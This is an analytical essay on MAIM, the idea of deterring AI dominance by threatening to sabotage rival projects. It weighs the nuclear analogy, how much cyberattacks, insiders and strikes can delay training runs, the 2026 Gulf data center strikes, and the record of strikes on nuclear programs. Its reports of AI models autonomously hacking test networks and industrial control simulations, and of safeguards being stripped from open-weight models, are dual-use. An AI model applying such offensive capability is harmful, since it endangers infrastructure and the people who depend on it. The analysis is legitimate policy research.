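These are one person's guesses, and raising each estimate to 80 percent would double the total to about 51 percent. The second premise requires China to carry out attacks, so most of the 25 percent consists of cases in which the United States ignored the threat and gave way only after the damage, which is not deterrence in the strict sense. If the United States held back because it expected an attack, MAIM would have worked better, but the second premise would be false.

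The normative claim depends partly on what would happen without MAIM. Critics at the RAND Corporation warned that states might attack too early because they misjudged a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this danger but blame it on the race to superintelligence. They argue that states would attack anyway, and that MAIM adds rules, warnings and inspections to what would otherwise be unplanned sabotage. This argument is persuasive if attacks are likely anyway. But if most governments would never have considered attacking, encouraging them to prepare cyberweapons and announce conditions for using them could make an attack more likely.

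Someone who expects MAIM to slow AI down might still prefer a race. Delaney compares a negotiated slowdown, sabotage that escalates to nuclear war, and an American race that China does not interrupt. The value of the slowdown depends on how likely the extra time is to let researchers make superintelligence safe, and on how good a future shared by the United States and China would be.

People who agree about how MAIM works can still disagree about whether to support it, because they value the possible outcomes differently. To take invented numbers, suppose the chance of making superintelligence safe is 80 percent with a slowdown and 50 percent in a race. If a safe future counts as 100, and both nuclear war and unsafe superintelligence count as 0, the race is worth 50, and MAIM is worth more as long as its risk of nuclear war is below 37.5 percent. But someone who valued a safe future shared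 with China at only 70 would accept a risk of no more than about 11 percent.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but Hendrycks told Frazier that he used it largely as an allusion. Wildeford and Delaney took the comparison more seriously and listed seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack crosses an unmistakable line, and the victim can see it coming and tell who launched it. Enough of the victim's weapons survive to strike back, and they will almost certainly reach their targets. The weapons stay under their owners' control, and both sides know that all these conditions hold.

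Wildeford and Delaney judged that MAIM lacks four of these conditions: a clear line, visibility, attribution and mutual understanding. They were unsure about the others. They worried that attribution could fail because an AI system could imitate another country's methods, or because nobody could tell who was behind a swarm of autonomous attackers. They also doubted that a country hit by advanced AI would still be able to retaliate.

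Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 that these two objections confuse MAIM with deterrence by retaliation. The two systems work differently:

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What it should prevent | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through superintelligence |
| The threat | To destroy the attacker's country | To disable the project |
| When the threatened state acts | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
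| What that state needs | Weapons that survive a first strike | A way to reach the project in time |

Because the sabotage would happen before anyone had superintelligence, the saboteur would not have to survive an attack by it. The project's owner would not have to know who was responsible, since the training run would be ruined either way. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, which criticizes MAIM on other grounds, also notes that retaliation is not MAIM's core mechanism.

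Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption, though many maiming attacks would be preventive in the usual sense. The label matters less to the mechanism than the timing does, and a simple model shows why. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) asks how valuable victory would have to be before a nuclear first strike was worth the risk. If *p* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of launching it, the threshold is:

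V = (I + (1 − p) × D) / p

If the launch cost is 10 and retaliation would do 1,000 in damage, victory must be worth about 122 to justify a strike with a 90 percent chance of disarming the enemy, and 9,100 if the chance is only 10 percent. Weapons that can survive a first strike therefore make waiting the better choice, and it is safe as long as the other side waits too.

In the paper's model of an AI race, waiting is unsafe for the follower because it loses whether or not the leader keeps control of its AI. Retaliation comes too late either way, so a threat can protect the follower only if it takes effect before the leader finishes. This supports the reply to Wildeford and Delaney on retaliation.

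The reply on attribution is weaker. Anonymous sabotage can stop a training run, but Hendrycks and Khoja also want early attacks to serve as a warning to a government that it has crossed a line. That works only if the government recognizes the sabotage and has some idea who is objecting. If its engineers mistake the damage for an ordinary fault, they will repair it and carry on. If the government does know who attacked it, it can negotiate with the attacker, but it can also retaliate.

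Even if MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution, it differs from mutual assured destruction in other ways. The commenter who defended it agreed that poor visibility and uncertainty about whether attacks would work make it less stable. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that nuclear deterrence has survived even though its assumptions often fit reality poorly. They compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, but Iran had no comparable way to stop an American one. The United States and China could each answer sabotage with sabotage or something worse, and fear of that could keep either from carrying out its threat.

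*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history, including *Superintelligence Strategy*, and found that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. Researchers can use it to find terms for describing a standoff and to identify policies that are unlikely to carry over. It does not settle which threat a government should make. In one of the reviewed works, Baum and colleagues (2022) suggested that AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if they threatened to retaliate against attacks on their essential AI infrastructure. Wildeford and Delaney describe a similar option, in which the United States would promise massive retaliation for any maiming attack while hardening its projects and hiding their progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreements about when and how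 states would attack.

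## How much damage can sabotage or bombing do to an AI project?

The delay an attack causes an AI project depends mostly on how hard it is to replace what it destroyed. A developer that loses a copy of its model weights can restore them from another copy. A building full of advanced chips is much harder to replace, because construction is slow and the chips are scarce.

| Attack | What the project loses | How the developer recovers |
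|---|---|---|
| Insiders | Work since the last clean copy of the model, and trust among staff | Returns to the clean copy, investigates and restricts access |
| Cyberattack | The same work, and sometimes the use of its machines | Restores its software and closes the hole |
| Power and cooling | Running time, and equipment if the attack is destructive | Uses backup systems, makes repairs or moves the work |
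| Chip supply | Future growth and replacements for failed chips | Gets more out of the chips it has and looks for other suppliers |
| Missiles and drones | Buildings, chips and any data stored only there | Resumes from a copy at another site and rebuilds |

### Tampering with a training run

Developers regularly save copies of a half-trained model, called checkpoints, mainly so they can resume training after chip failures, which are constant in a large cluster. Checkpoints also limit what a saboteur can achieve, because if an insider or a hacker corrupts the weights, the engineers can go back to a checkpoint from before the attack.

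The delay then depends on how long the tampering goes unnoticed. Suppose someone starts corrupting a 100-day training run on day 40. If the engineers notice on day 43, they lose three days of computing, plus the time to find the cause. If they notice only when they test the finished model, they lose 60 days.

MIRI's David Abecassis expects developers to notice sabotage early, because they track a model's performance meticulously during pre-training. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage would be easy to hide, since the results of a training run vary by chance and are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong. Both could be right about different attacks. Developers should notice damage bad enough to ruin the model, but they might mistake slighter damage for bad luck. However, a slightly damaged model might still be dangerous.

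AI companies can be slow to notice trouble on their own networks, as OpenAI was when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Those agents were running on test machines, though, and a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars probably gets closer attention.

Insiders can cause delays that can't be fixed by restoring the model from a checkpoint. A company that suspects one of its researchers has to recheck that person's work, limit who can access the model, and perhaps dismiss people it needs. Training might resume within days while research stays slow for months.

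Malicious software can also damage the machines themselves. Abecassis doubts that it could disable enough of them, because an AI developer's hardware may come from different manufacturers and be run by different operators, and staff can switch the machines off once they notice the attack. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have affected.

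### Hacking by AI systems

AI is making it much easier to break into computer networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every run they completed, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. As recently as April, the notable result was Claude Mythos Preview's success against a small, weakly defended network.

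GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts to hack a network. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, a setup error gave it a head start, and no security team was watching the network.

Results on real products are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested whether the model could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. It solved 39 percent of the challenges rated hard, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top category, "Elite." The most valuable AI projects ought to be closer in difficulty to the Elite challenges than to an unwatched test network, although remarks like Hendrycks's about Slack suggest that some are not.

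Even after breaking in, an intruder can cause a long delay only by doing something the developer can't quickly undo, such as corrupting a training run for weeks without anyone noticing or destroying every copy of the model. A developer that keeps some checkpoints disconnected from its network can recover even from a thorough intrusion. The AISI result is therefore stronger evidence that projects are easy to break into than that they are easy to stop.

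### Power, cooling and chips

If an attacker cuts a data center's outside power, the project mostly loses time. On-site generators may keep the chips running, as Colgan and colleagues found in two recent grid failures. If they don't, work can resume once power returns. A cooling failure also forces a shutdown, but it need not ruin the chips, which are designed to slow down or switch off before they overheat. To cause a longer delay, an attacker has to physically damage equipment that has a long waiting list for replacements.

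AI can already attack simulations of the industrial control systems that run power plants and cooling equipment. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to solve AISI's "Cooling Tower" simulation, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

Cutting off the chip supply works more slowly because existing clusters keep running, but the developer can't expand or easily replace what it loses. Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could block the best AI chips for months or years. Taiwan makes most of those chips for American companies, so damage to its factories would set back American AI. It would also hurt makers of phones, cars and medical equipment around the world.

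American export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, offer some evidence of what a long shortage does. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei increased its chip production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's.

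Yet Chinese models have stayed close to American ones. Wildeford and Delaney put the gap at about six months in April 2025, and Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi still place China "at the frontier of the global model race" in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026). China has kept up partly by using its chips more efficiently, and it can buy or rent some foreign ones. A rival that tries to stop an AI project by cutting off its chips should therefore expect a much smaller effect on the models than on the number of chips. But the controls are leaky, and a blockade or a destroyed factory would reduce the chip supply more.

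An attacker could also try to stop a data center from opening. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) suggests that foreign propaganda could add to local resentment of data centers and of the power and water projects they need. The developer could usually build somewhere else after some delay.

### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers

In 2026 Iran gave the first real demonstration of what missiles and drones do to large commercial data centers. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran at the end of February. Before dawn on March 1, Iranian Shahed drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing division. The strikes started fires and knocked out banking apps across a region of 50 million people, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026).

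Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon confirmed the two direct hits and the near miss, and reported structural damage, power loss and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, uses the company's statements to trace what followed.

AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, groups of buildings separate enough that one should keep running if another fails. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, which took the whole region offline. Amazon later said the damage there exceeded what its redundancy could withstand.

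On September 15, six and a half months after the first strikes, Amazon announced that it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain. It had permanently lost one of its three zones in the UAE and was still working on the other two. Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) reports that the company could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE. Amazon promised updates on the UAE "in the coming months" and on Bahrain in early 2027. It said that most customers had moved elsewhere, using backups if they had them.

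Iran has claimed more damage than has been confirmed. On July 21, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, announced that its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. The next day, TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent evidence for this and noted that Amazon's Bahrain region had already been offline for months.

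Two weeks later *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN article carried by Egypt Independent, treated the July attack as real and described satellite images of extensive damage. Amazon declined to comment. The site had already been damaged in the spring, so it is unclear how much damage the July missiles added. Amazon confirmed in September that the region's data is gone, but not that cruise missiles destroyed it.

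Iran justified its attacks by saying that Amazon provided cloud services to American military intelligence, and it called the July attack retaliation for an American strike on its unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin. The IRGC also published a list of 29 technology sites in the region that it planned to hit, including some owned by Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. It separately threatened Stargate UAE, a planned AI data center in Abu Dhabi whose backers include OpenAI. CNN describes a broader strategy of responding to military strength with economic damage. The Gulf states had tied their AI plans to the United States, and Iran could punish them for it with cheap drones.

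Responsible Statecraft argues that the United States had made these data centers military targets by running wartime work on commercial clouds. It cites reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets in Iran. Those reports don't establish that the data centers in the UAE or Bahrain were doing any of this work. The United States also attacked an Iranian data center, and CNN counted at least five data centers that the two countries had hit by August.

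The strikes also affected sites that no drone hit. In May 2025 the UAE had announced a 5-gigawatt data center complex. OpenAI was to be its first tenant and eventually use a fifth of the capacity. By September 2026 OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). The war is an obvious reason to hesitate, but the Journal's sources do not say that it was the only one. Insurance for data centers became more expensive, and some insurers would not cover certain risks. The Gulf governments still wanted to build and had the money, and the UAE was considering putting data centers underground, as Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports.

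### What the Gulf strikes imply for frontier training

The strikes support the claim that data centers are easy to damage. A handful of drones, each far cheaper than the equipment it threatened, put buildings out of use for more than half a year. An insurance executive told CNN that data centers are basically giant warehouses full of expensive equipment, and that not much can protect them from bombs and drones. The estimated gap between American and Chinese AI is about six months, so a similar delay to the leading project could let its rival catch up.

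However, these cloud sites served banks, companies and government offices, and nobody has reported that a frontier training run was under way in any of them. Permanent data loss is probably the least important kind of damage for an AI developer. AWS lost data that customers had stored in only one place, but a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has good reason to keep copies of its weights in several places.

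Losing computing power could hurt an AI developer more than it hurt Amazon's customers. Most of those customers needed only a small share of AWS's worldwide capacity, so they could move their work to other data centers. A frontier training run may need a hundred thousand chips with fast links between them, and few places have that many to spare. The record for capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, so a developer that lost a record-setting site and fell back on one half its size would have the capacity that the leading site had about seven months earlier. The setback might be smaller if a partner lent the developer a large cluster, or larger if the attacker hit the second site too.

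Location also made these attacks easier. The UAE and Bahrain are across the Gulf from Iran, within reach of cheap drones. The largest American sites are in places such as Indiana and Tennessee, and China would need far more advanced weapons to strike them from outside the country. Drones smuggled into the United States might get around the distance, but either kind of attack would start a war with a nuclear power.

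The outage was long partly because of the war, since Amazon had little reason to install expensive new equipment while Iran was still threatening to destroy it. Repairs might go faster after a single strike in peacetime. But a state that had bombed one data center to stop an AI project would probably threaten to bomb its replacement, so the owner might also hesitate to rebuild.

### Large American targets and scattered Chinese ones

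American AI projects offer bigger targets than Chinese ones. Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centers, but it has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which has the most of any site in the world. Cottier and Bye (2026) made this comparison from satellite images and public documents in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, and they expect the gap to remain large until at least 2028.

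Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Horinger campus has the computing power of about 81,000 H100 chips and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. Destroying Colossus 2 would remove about 14 times as much computing power as destroying Horinger. If China and the United States each bombed the other's largest site, the United States would lose far more computing power.

China's other data centers are spread out. Everlyn and colleagues track more than 1,000 facilities, run by over 60 operators, with a total capacity of more than 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. Most of these buildings do ordinary computing and could not take over a frontier training run as they stand. But they give Chinese developers many places to put chips, and an attacker would have to work out which ones mattered.

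American companies can recover from an attack more easily than Chinese ones. Chinese companies can put up buildings fast, but they have much more trouble getting new advanced chips, so the chips they lose are harder to replace. Chinese projects are therefore more vulnerable to a long campaign of attacks than American projects, which are more vulnerable to a single attack.

### What it costs to dig in or spread out

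A developer that expected an attack could bury its data center. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. At Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt, the same money would buy perhaps five to ten gigawatts of capacity above ground. The developer would also have to remove an enormous amount of heat from the underground site and would find it very hard to enlarge later.

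Lost time may be a bigger obstacle to building data centers underground than money. If the computing capacity of the largest single site keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about 35-fold during three extra years of construction. The owner of a bunker might fall behind rivals whose data centers were easy to bomb but were never attacked. Progress in chips may slow down, which would make building underground more attractive.

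Burying chips under rock also doesn't protect them from insiders or hackers. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a rival could sabotage the project during the long construction, or threaten something else the owner valued. These are good reasons to doubt that a government could make a project invulnerable, but it might only need to bury enough chips to finish a nearly complete model.

Spreading a training run over many sites avoids the digging. In a plan like Epoch AI's 23-site sketch, the builder would pay for extra land, equipment and links, which would also be possible targets. According to *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, by Introl, a company that sells data center services, China has switched on a network that connects 40 cities and supposedly reaches 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center. At that efficiency, a 100-day run would take only about two days longer. But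 the figure is a claim about the network, not a result from a frontier training run.

Spreading a project across many sites protects it better against a complete halt than against a long delay. If an attacker strikes all 23 sites and has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only about 9 percent. But on average only about two sites would survive, leaving a tenth of the original capacity, and the rest of a three-month training run would take ten times as long. The project would nominally continue, but its rivals would have years to catch up.

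To get that result, the attacker would have to hit 23 sites in another country, which would be a major air campaign. Abecassis similarly argues that conventional weapons in general have trouble reaching enough of the hardware, and that a government may not be willing to use them because everyone could see who did it.

### Delay or halt?

Abecassis concludes that sabotage can slow an AI project but probably can't stop it. He draws partly on two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, in which people play governments and AI companies and decide how to respond as the technology advances. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, but both kept making progress, though more slowly. Abecassis had not come across a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development.

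He admits that this is a small sample. A tabletop exercise is also weak evidence about engineering, because the players can do only as much damage as the organizers' rules allow. It is better evidence about behavior. The players didn't give up when someone sabotaged their projects, and a real government might not either if it thought its survival was at stake.

Another reason to expect only a delay is that much of the world's AI hardware is outside the giant sites. Destroying all 13 of the large American sites in Epoch AI's database in late 2025 would have left about 85 percent of the world's AI computing capacity intact, though much of it was in smaller clusters less suited to a huge training run.

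The damage also depends on what kind of training the project has left to do. Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that a large pre-training run may be relatively easy to sabotage, while a small amount of further training on an existing model could be very difficult to prevent. Recent progress has come increasingly from this further training. If a developer already had a strong model and needed only a modest cluster to make it dangerous, bombing the biggest data center might come too late.

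Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat alone could cause some delay, because a determined state would spend money on protection that it could have spent on research.

Whether a delay is enough depends on what the attacker fears. If it fears that its rival will lose control of an AI system, any delay helps, because researchers get more time to learn how to make the system safe. If it fears domination, the size of the rival's lead matters more than the date the rival finishes. Sabotage that slows both countries equally leaves the leader in front. Delaying only the leader could close a six-month gap, but the follower would then have the most advanced project and a reason to expect the next attack.

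The evidence so far supports Abecassis's doubts that covert sabotage can halt a project, and the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that a physical attack can do serious damage. Checkpoints and scattered hardware limit what a hacker or an insider can achieve, but Amazon's experience suggests they help much less when a developer's main campus has burned down. This is awkward for MAIM's proponents, who hope that states will never need missiles.

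### The narrow band of security

Covert sabotage works only if the attacker can get in, so MAIM needs security that stops thieves but not rival governments. Barnett and Scher list this balance as one of the main uncertainties about a standoff based on sabotage. Terrorists or criminals can steal a dangerous model if security is too weak, but if it is too strong, governments can't see what their rivals are building or tamper with it. They would then have to guess at their rivals' progress and use missiles if they wanted to stop it.

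The band exists because governments have resources criminals lack. They can spend years on a single target, recruit or threaten its employees, intercept its communications and buy details of software flaws that nobody else knows about. A company might reasonably hope to stop a gang while assuming that a major intelligence service will always get in.

AI could narrow the band. A model that can break into a hardened network for $50 gives its user some of the skill that used to require a large team. OpenAI's public models have safeguards against this, but anyone can download an open-weight model and try to remove its safeguards. In AISI's internal tests in 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models in cyber ability. The gap was smaller in later tests, though AISI warns that these tests do not show whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in ability.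 If open-weight models do match them, criminals may soon have tools that only the leading AI companies and their government partners have now.

A company that wants to stop those criminals will need much better defenses, which will also make it harder for Chinese and American spies to get in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy results by telling organizations to reassess their resilience. This is sensible advice for any business, but an AI company that followed it thoroughly could end up above the band without meaning to threaten anyone.

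Governments could try to keep data centers vulnerable to other states while letting companies protect their models from thieves. Barnett and Scher ask whether there is an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers," meaning a way for rivals to disable a project that doesn't depend on its owner being careless. They also suggest an agreement not to put data centers in bunkers or on submarines. But arrangements like these would need a good deal of cooperation, and part of MAIM's appeal is that it could start without much.

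Even if security began within the band, it might not stay there. A saboteur that exploits a flaw risks revealing it to the victim, who can then fix it. Barnett and Scher worry that each side could eventually run out of methods as the other's defenses improved. A state would then have to either save its best access for an emergency, when it might no longer work, or use it early as a warning and risk losing it.

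## Have preventive strikes stopped weapons programs?

As far as anyone knows, no state has attacked an AI project to stop it, so the closest evidence comes from nuclear programs. Iraq, Syria and Iran have all lost nuclear equipment to foreign attacks, with very different results. The useful questions about each case are whether the attacker judged the danger correctly, how long the attack delayed the program, whether the target then tried harder or hid its work, and whether it retaliated.

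A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms from uranium in a reactor, or highly enriched uranium, which is mostly the rare isotope uranium-235. Making either one is usually the slowest part of a weapons program and the part that attackers target.

### What the Osirak reactor could do

In the mid-1970s Iraq wanted to buy a French reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France refused, but in 1975 it agreed to supply Osirak, a 70-megawatt research reactor much less suited to making plutonium. The political scientist Dan Reiter tells this history in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, drawing partly on the memoirs of Iraqi scientists. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, gave Israel good reason to worry in September 1975, when he publicly described the purchase as a first step toward "an Arab atomic weapon."

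Estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have made differ by a factor of eight. Even the most compact bomb design needs about 5 kilograms.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | About 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq's own program | About 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | About 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | About 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |

The US Congressional Research Service was more skeptical than any of these. It thought Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for one warhead, even if it evaded every inspection. The CIA thought Iraq could raise the reactor's output to 10 kilograms a year by surrounding the core with extra uranium, but could hardly do so unnoticed.

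French technicians were always working at the site and filed daily reports. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, were due every two to four weeks. To make enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used far more fuel than research required, and France could have stopped supplying it. France was also trying to switch Iraq from fuel enriched to 93 percent, which could itself have been used in a bomb, to a new fuel enriched to only 7 percent.

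Some people, including former IAEA official Roger Richter, doubted that inspections would work. Iraq had already kept inspectors out for a few months in 1980, after Iranian aircraft bombed the site, and it could have used the war with Iran as an excuse to black out the cameras. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed in 1980 and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

### The raid and what Iraq did next

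Israel first tried sabotage in April 1979, when its agents set off explosions at a French plant in La Seyne-sur-Mer and damaged the reactor cores before they could be shipped to Iraq. This caused only a short delay. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Iraq's reactor in less than two minutes, before it had started operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, and the UN Security Council condemned it.

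Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that without the strike, Saddam would have built three, four or five bombs and Israel would have faced another Holocaust. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* attributes part of that fear to the wars of 1948 and 1973, in which Iraq had fought Israel. Inspections did little to reassure the Israeli government because it expected the worst of Iraq.

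Saddam responded by building up the nuclear program. He had imprisoned Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, in 1979 on suspicion of working with the opposition. In September 1981 he brought Jafar back and told him that Iraq needed a deterrent against Israel and would develop it in secret. By Reiter's account, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* describes a smaller, tenfold increase in people and money at Iraq's main nuclear site.

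Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while the real work continued elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis to scatter and disguise their plants, to hide the heat that could reveal them, and to build walls that would blow out in an explosion and leave the rest of the building standing.

Without a reactor, Iraq turned to enriching uranium. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge and a plan to build 1,000, and Jafar expected to have enough material for a first bomb by 1993 or 1994. Then Iraq invaded Kuwait, and the American-led coalition that drove it out also bombed its nuclear plants. The UN inspectors who arrived after the war were surprised by how extensive the program was, according to The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*.

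Iraq, still at war with Iran, did not immediately retaliate for the raid. Libya proposed a joint attack on Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, but Iraq showed little interest. Ten years later, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona and missed.

### Did the raid keep Iraq from a bomb?

Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at as much as 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, who had worked on the US National Security Council, was more careful. He accepted that the raid only set Saddam back, but argued that the delay kept him from having a bomb in 1991, after which sanctions and inspections stopped him for good. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defense of the raid Reiter considers the best, argued that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved too difficult.

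Reiter thinks the raid gained Israel little or nothing. He believes inspectors would have caught Iraq misusing the reactor, and that Iraq could not have had a working bomb by 1991 anyway. Its scientists had still not solved several weapon design problems, including how to shape the explosives that compress the core.

Six years after Reiter's article, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* used new Iraqi sources to reach a more mixed conclusion. The raid forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, as Tamsett had argued. But it also triggered a secret weapons program where none had existed, and despite gross inefficiency that program was close to success a decade later. Her policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq had wanted to use Osirak to learn skills it could apply if it later got a better reactor free of inspections, rather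 than to make bomb material there.

Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer both criticize the raid but disagree about what Iraq was doing before 1981. Reiter writes that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon, but his source is Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whose reliability other insiders have attacked. If Braut-Hegghammer is right that no weapons program existed yet, Israel judged Saddam's ambitions correctly but overestimated how close he was to a bomb.

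The official American report on Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion also found that losing the reactor in the raid "compelled" Iraq to pursue a more clandestine enrichment program by the mid-1980s, as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005). An essay on the History News Network takes a middle position, that the raid devastated Iraq's program but also hardened Saddam's desire for a bomb.

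Much of this dispute depends on whether inspections would have worked. If Osirak had started up in 1982 and nobody had caught Iraq diverting plutonium, Iraq would have had enough for a bomb within the year by Israel's estimate, or in 1987 by the CIA's. Its enrichment program would not have produced enough uranium for a bomb until 1993 or 1994, so by those estimates the raid would have delayed Iraq by roughly 6 to 12 years. By the Congressional Research Service's estimate, the raid might have caused no delay. If inspectors or French technicians would have caught the diversion, Osirak would never have supplied the plutonium for a bomb.

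Even without the raid, Saddam might have started a secret program a few years later if inspectors had frustrated him at Osirak. Reiter accepts this possibility but thinks the raid made him start sooner. Orders and budgets dated before June 1981 could show what Saddam had already decided, but not what he would have done had the reactor survived, or how firm France would have been. The Modern War Institute suggests that Iraq might have got its bomb had it not invaded Kuwait.

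### Attacks on nuclear programs since 1941

Osirak is a single case, and both sides can fit it to their argument. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every known instance between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. They then tested statistically what made states more likely to attack or seriously consider it.

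A state was more likely to attack another's weapons program if the two had a history of violent conflict, if the target was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policies were opposed. Neither the prospect of military retaliation nor international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. These findings concern when states attack and do not measure whether the attacks work.

The finding also fits poorly with some individual cases. Fuhrmann's history describes an Indian plan in the 1980s to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, which Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved and then called off at the last minute. One reason was fear of condemnation. The United States decided against bombing North Korea in 1994 partly because of the likely military toll. These cases and the finding can both be right, since a factor can matter in a few decisions without having a measurable effect across a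 whole dataset.

Fuhrmann and Kreps then examined 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007 to see whether they delayed a bomb. Peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime raids were less effective because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. In 1991, for example, American aircraft left some Iraqi facilities untouched because the United States did not know about them.

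The result for peacetime attacks rests on only two strikes, Israel's attacks on Osirak and, in 2007, on a Syrian reactor. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, point out that Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their work in one place. States are more likely to bomb a target they expect to destroy, so the average delay from past attacks is probably longer than a state should expect from attacking a harder target.

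The delays also came when attackers struck long before a bomb was near. That leaves them acting when the evidence of danger is weakest.

Counting only open airstrikes misses much of what states do to each other's programs. *Replication Data for*, a newer study by Horschig, covers attacks meant to prevent a country from getting nuclear weapons between 1942 and 2023, and finds an upward trend. Killing people, usually scientists, was the most common method, ahead of airstrikes, sabotage and cyberattacks.

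### Syria's reactor, 2007

In the spring of 2007 Israel showed the United States evidence that Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush wrote in his memoirs that the mission would have been easy, but that attacking a sovereign country without warning or justification "would create severe blowback." American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but much less confident that Syria had a weapons program, because they had not found a plant for extracting plutonium.

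Israel bombed the reactor that September, before it started operating. Syria denied that it was a reactor and bulldozed the site, apparently to keep the IAEA from learning more. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor, as Israel had believed, but nobody has shown how far Syria had got with the other work needed to build a weapon.

As far as anyone knows, Syria has not rebuilt the reactor, and it had little chance to because civil war broke out in 2011. It depended on a foreign supplier for technology it could not easily produce itself. Braut-Hegghammer's brief suggests that an attack is most likely to discourage a state at this early stage, when starting again looks too expensive and few suppliers are willing to help.

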